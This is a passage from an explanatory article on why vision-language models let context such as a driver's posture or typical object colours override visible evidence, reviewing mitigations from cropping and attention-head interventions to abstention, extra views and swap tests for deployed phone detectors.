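Closer views helped the two commercial models and did little or nothing for the six open ones. The comparison overstates even this benefit because it reports the better of two views for each model. InternVL gave fewer of the usual answers when given a crop, but it replaced them with unclear answers rather than correct ones.

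Showing a model the evidence more clearly may fail because the model had already picked it up. Vo and colleagues trained a classifier that could find a fifth leg in the output of a model's vision component, even though the complete model answered "four". Enlarging the legs doesn't fix whatever loses that information afterwards. The wording of the question can also reintroduce misleading context that a crop has removed. In their main tests, Sun and colleagues told the models what is usual before asking what was in the picture, so even a crop without misleading scenery came with misleading text. This makes their benchmark a harsh test, and models might use crops better with neutral questions.

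A better view is not enough for some tasks. Crops helped with the colours and other features of common objects (+4.4 points on average), but no view helped with counting. Enlargement helped models detect that the tumour in a brain scan came from a different type of scan than the tissue around it (+5.3 points).

The researchers also knew where to crop. A deployed system, such as a traffic camera, has to find the important region first, and it may choose the wrong one if it relies on context. Cropping to a driver's hand to check for a phone is fairly easy, but a crop that includes the ear still shows the posture, and a tighter one may leave too few pixels to identify anything.

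Seven of the eight models were more accurate when shown the unaltered picture beside the altered one, and GPT-5's accuracy rose by 7.8 points. In practice, a matching ordinary picture would rarely be available.

Bersch and colleagues tried to recover evidence that a vision transformer had detected but not used. They re-ranked its candidate answers by how much support each had in individual image patches. Accuracy rose by up to 5.7 points on the images they used to develop the method, so the gain on new images may be smaller. The method fixed about nine errors of the kind it targeted for every correct answer it made wrong. It can't help when the patches contain little evidence of the object, which was the more common cause of failure.

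A developer can also warn the model that context may be irrelevant. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which vision-language models rated words, for example for how concrete they are, while looking at a picture. Telling the models that the picture might be irrelevant brought their ratings of abstract words closer to people's, but made their ratings of concrete words worse. The warning seems to have made the models discount useful pictures along with useless ones. Similarly, a model warned to ignore a driver's posture could lose a useful cue when the phone is hard to see.

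### Changing the network while it answers

Some researchers look for the parts of a network that determine which source a model follows when sources conflict. Each layer of a vision-language model contains *attention heads*, small components that move information between parts of the input. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two models pictures that contradict common knowledge. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the models had to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the models favour "moon".

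By converting each head's output into scores for the possible next words, they found 20 heads that most strongly favoured the usual word and 20 that favoured the word matching the picture. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the models, has 1,024 heads in all. They then changed the weights that the selected heads gave to their inputs:

$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)A_{\text{image}}, \qquad A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)A_{\text{text}}$$

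The first change applies to the heads that favour the picture, and the second to those that favour stored knowledge. A positive λ therefore pushes the model towards "moon" and a negative one towards "sun". LLaVA-NeXT originally preferred the usual word in 27% of cases, and changing the selected heads could raise this to 74% or lower it to 16%. Changing 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the selected heads matter for this decision.

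When Ortu and colleagues reduced attention to the picture in the attention heads that favoured it, accuracy on POPE did not change. Ordinary recognition apparently doesn't depend on these heads. But most POPE questions are about objects that fit their pictures, so accuracy might not drop even if the model got worse at recognising unexpected objects.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (*Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, 2026) asked five models about the recoloured objects from *Pixels Versus Priors*, such as the blue strawberry. They asked what colour the object was "here" and what colour it "usually" is, then copied the output of single attention heads from one run to the other to see which heads changed the answer. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect.

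Switching off the heads that promoted answers from stored knowledge made the models replace the usual colour with the visible one in 68 to 96% of cases. It changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from stored knowledge. The effect was weaker with more varied pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, where 38 to 59% of the knowledge-based answers changed, though those tests used only 17 to 33 examples per model.

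Switching off the heads that supply stored knowledge would be a flawed remedy, because a model without them could rarely report that strawberries are usually red when shown a blue one. Lietzow and colleagues also included only cases in which a model had correctly answered questions about both the usual and the visible colour, so their experiment doesn't establish that the same heads cause models to report the usual colour when asked about the visible one. All five models were small, with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

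Both studies test conflicts between stored knowledge and the image, but the driver's posture and the phone are both in the image. Making a model attend more to the image would strengthen both cues, and might strengthen the posture more because an arm covers more of the image than a phone does. To find heads that carry action cues, researchers would have to change only the posture, keeping the question and the object the same, and look for the heads whose output changes the answer.

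### What a model loses without context

Bersch and colleagues also removed objects from images and filled in the gaps. Six models still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with 2.9% by chance. A background is therefore rarely enough to identify an object, but it rules out many alternatives. This helps most when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden.

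The driver example shows roughly how large the trade-off is. The table compares a model that ignores posture with one that combines the cues in the best way for the original drivers, whose posture gives the right answer 95% of the time. As before, half of the drivers hold phones.

| How often the object evidence is right | Ignores posture | Uses posture, drivers unchanged | Uses posture after it becomes uninformative |
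|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (clear view) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 80% (ordinary view) | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| 60% (mostly hidden) | 60% | 95% | 50% |

With a clear view, ignoring the posture loses no points, because the best rule already follows the object. With a poor view, it loses up to 35 points if drivers behave as they did in training, and gains 10 to 30 if they don't. Only a better camera reliably improves the result however the drivers behave.

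Replacing the background with grey doesn't remove all of the context either. When Vilas and colleagues tested this on two models, the models picked the right scene from eight options in 42% and 31% of cases even when they misnamed the object. The grey background helped one model and hindered the other.

### Reporting uncertainty or looking again

A model can also use context without letting it settle a conflict. Suppose it answers only when the posture and an ordinary view of the object agree. It then answers 77 of 100 pictures and gets 76 right, or 99%. It doesn't answer the other 23, which include most of the pictures of an empty hand held to an ear.

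Answering only when the posture and the object evidence agree offers less protection once drivers change their habits. If the posture becomes uninformative, the two agree in 50 pictures out of 100, and the model is wrong about 10 of those. Its accuracy on the pictures it answers falls to 80%, which is no better than ignoring the posture. However, the share it declines to answer rises from 23% to 50%, which the operator can see without knowing the right answers. A sudden rise would be a reason to check whether people are behaving differently.

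Training has to reward a model for answering "I cannot tell", but the reward that Li and colleagues used in fine-tuning gives no accuracy point for that answer. Someone also has to review the pictures that the model leaves undecided. A reviewer who sees the same blurred hand at the same ear may make the same mistake, as may have happened with the Dutch fines.

Another view adds new evidence. If the posture suggests a phone and one ordinary view shows an empty hand, the probability that the hand is empty is 17%. A second, independent view that also shows an empty hand raises the odds to (4 × 4)/19, or a probability of 46%. A third raises the probability to 77%, making an empty hand more likely than not despite the posture.

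The views have to be independent for this to work. Ten frames taken within a second repeat the same blur and the same fingers blocking the view. A different angle is better, as in the robot test where two other cameras showed that the grapes were still on the table. A robot can often move its camera or try to lift the object. A traffic camera captures each car only briefly, so when the evidence conflicts, it may be better not to fine the driver. A school that receives a gun alert is less able to wait, but it can check other cameras while staff look at the first picture.

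### Which swap tests a deployer needs

To find out whether a phone detector relies on posture, the police would need pictures of volunteers in parked cars, taken with their own cameras. They can't learn this from a higher score on a public benchmark.

| Pictures to compare | What a changed answer would mean |
|---|---|
| Empty hand at the ear and on the wheel | Posture causes false reports |
| Phone at the ear and in front of the chest | Posture causes misses |
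| Phone and ice pack in the same grip at the ear | The detector can use the object evidence |
| Phone at the ear, before and after painting it out | The detector needs the phone to report one |

The answer should stay the same in the first two comparisons and change in the last two. The hand has to cover the same amount of the object in both pictures of a pair. The testers should repeat each comparison with clear and poor views. As on UNSCENE, a detector should get credit only when it is right about both pictures of a pair. The testers should also record hits and false alarms separately for each posture, since a mitigation may only have made the detector report objects less often overall.

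Tests of a mitigation would also need ordinary road pictures, with phones as rare as they are in real driving, to measure what the mitigation makes worse. They should include cues that the developers did not use in training, because a detector trained to disregard a hand at the ear may still rely on a tilted head.

Measuring a false-alarm rate accurately takes a large sample. If a detector makes no mistakes on 300 pictures of people holding an empty hand to their ear, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 drivers who touch an ear.
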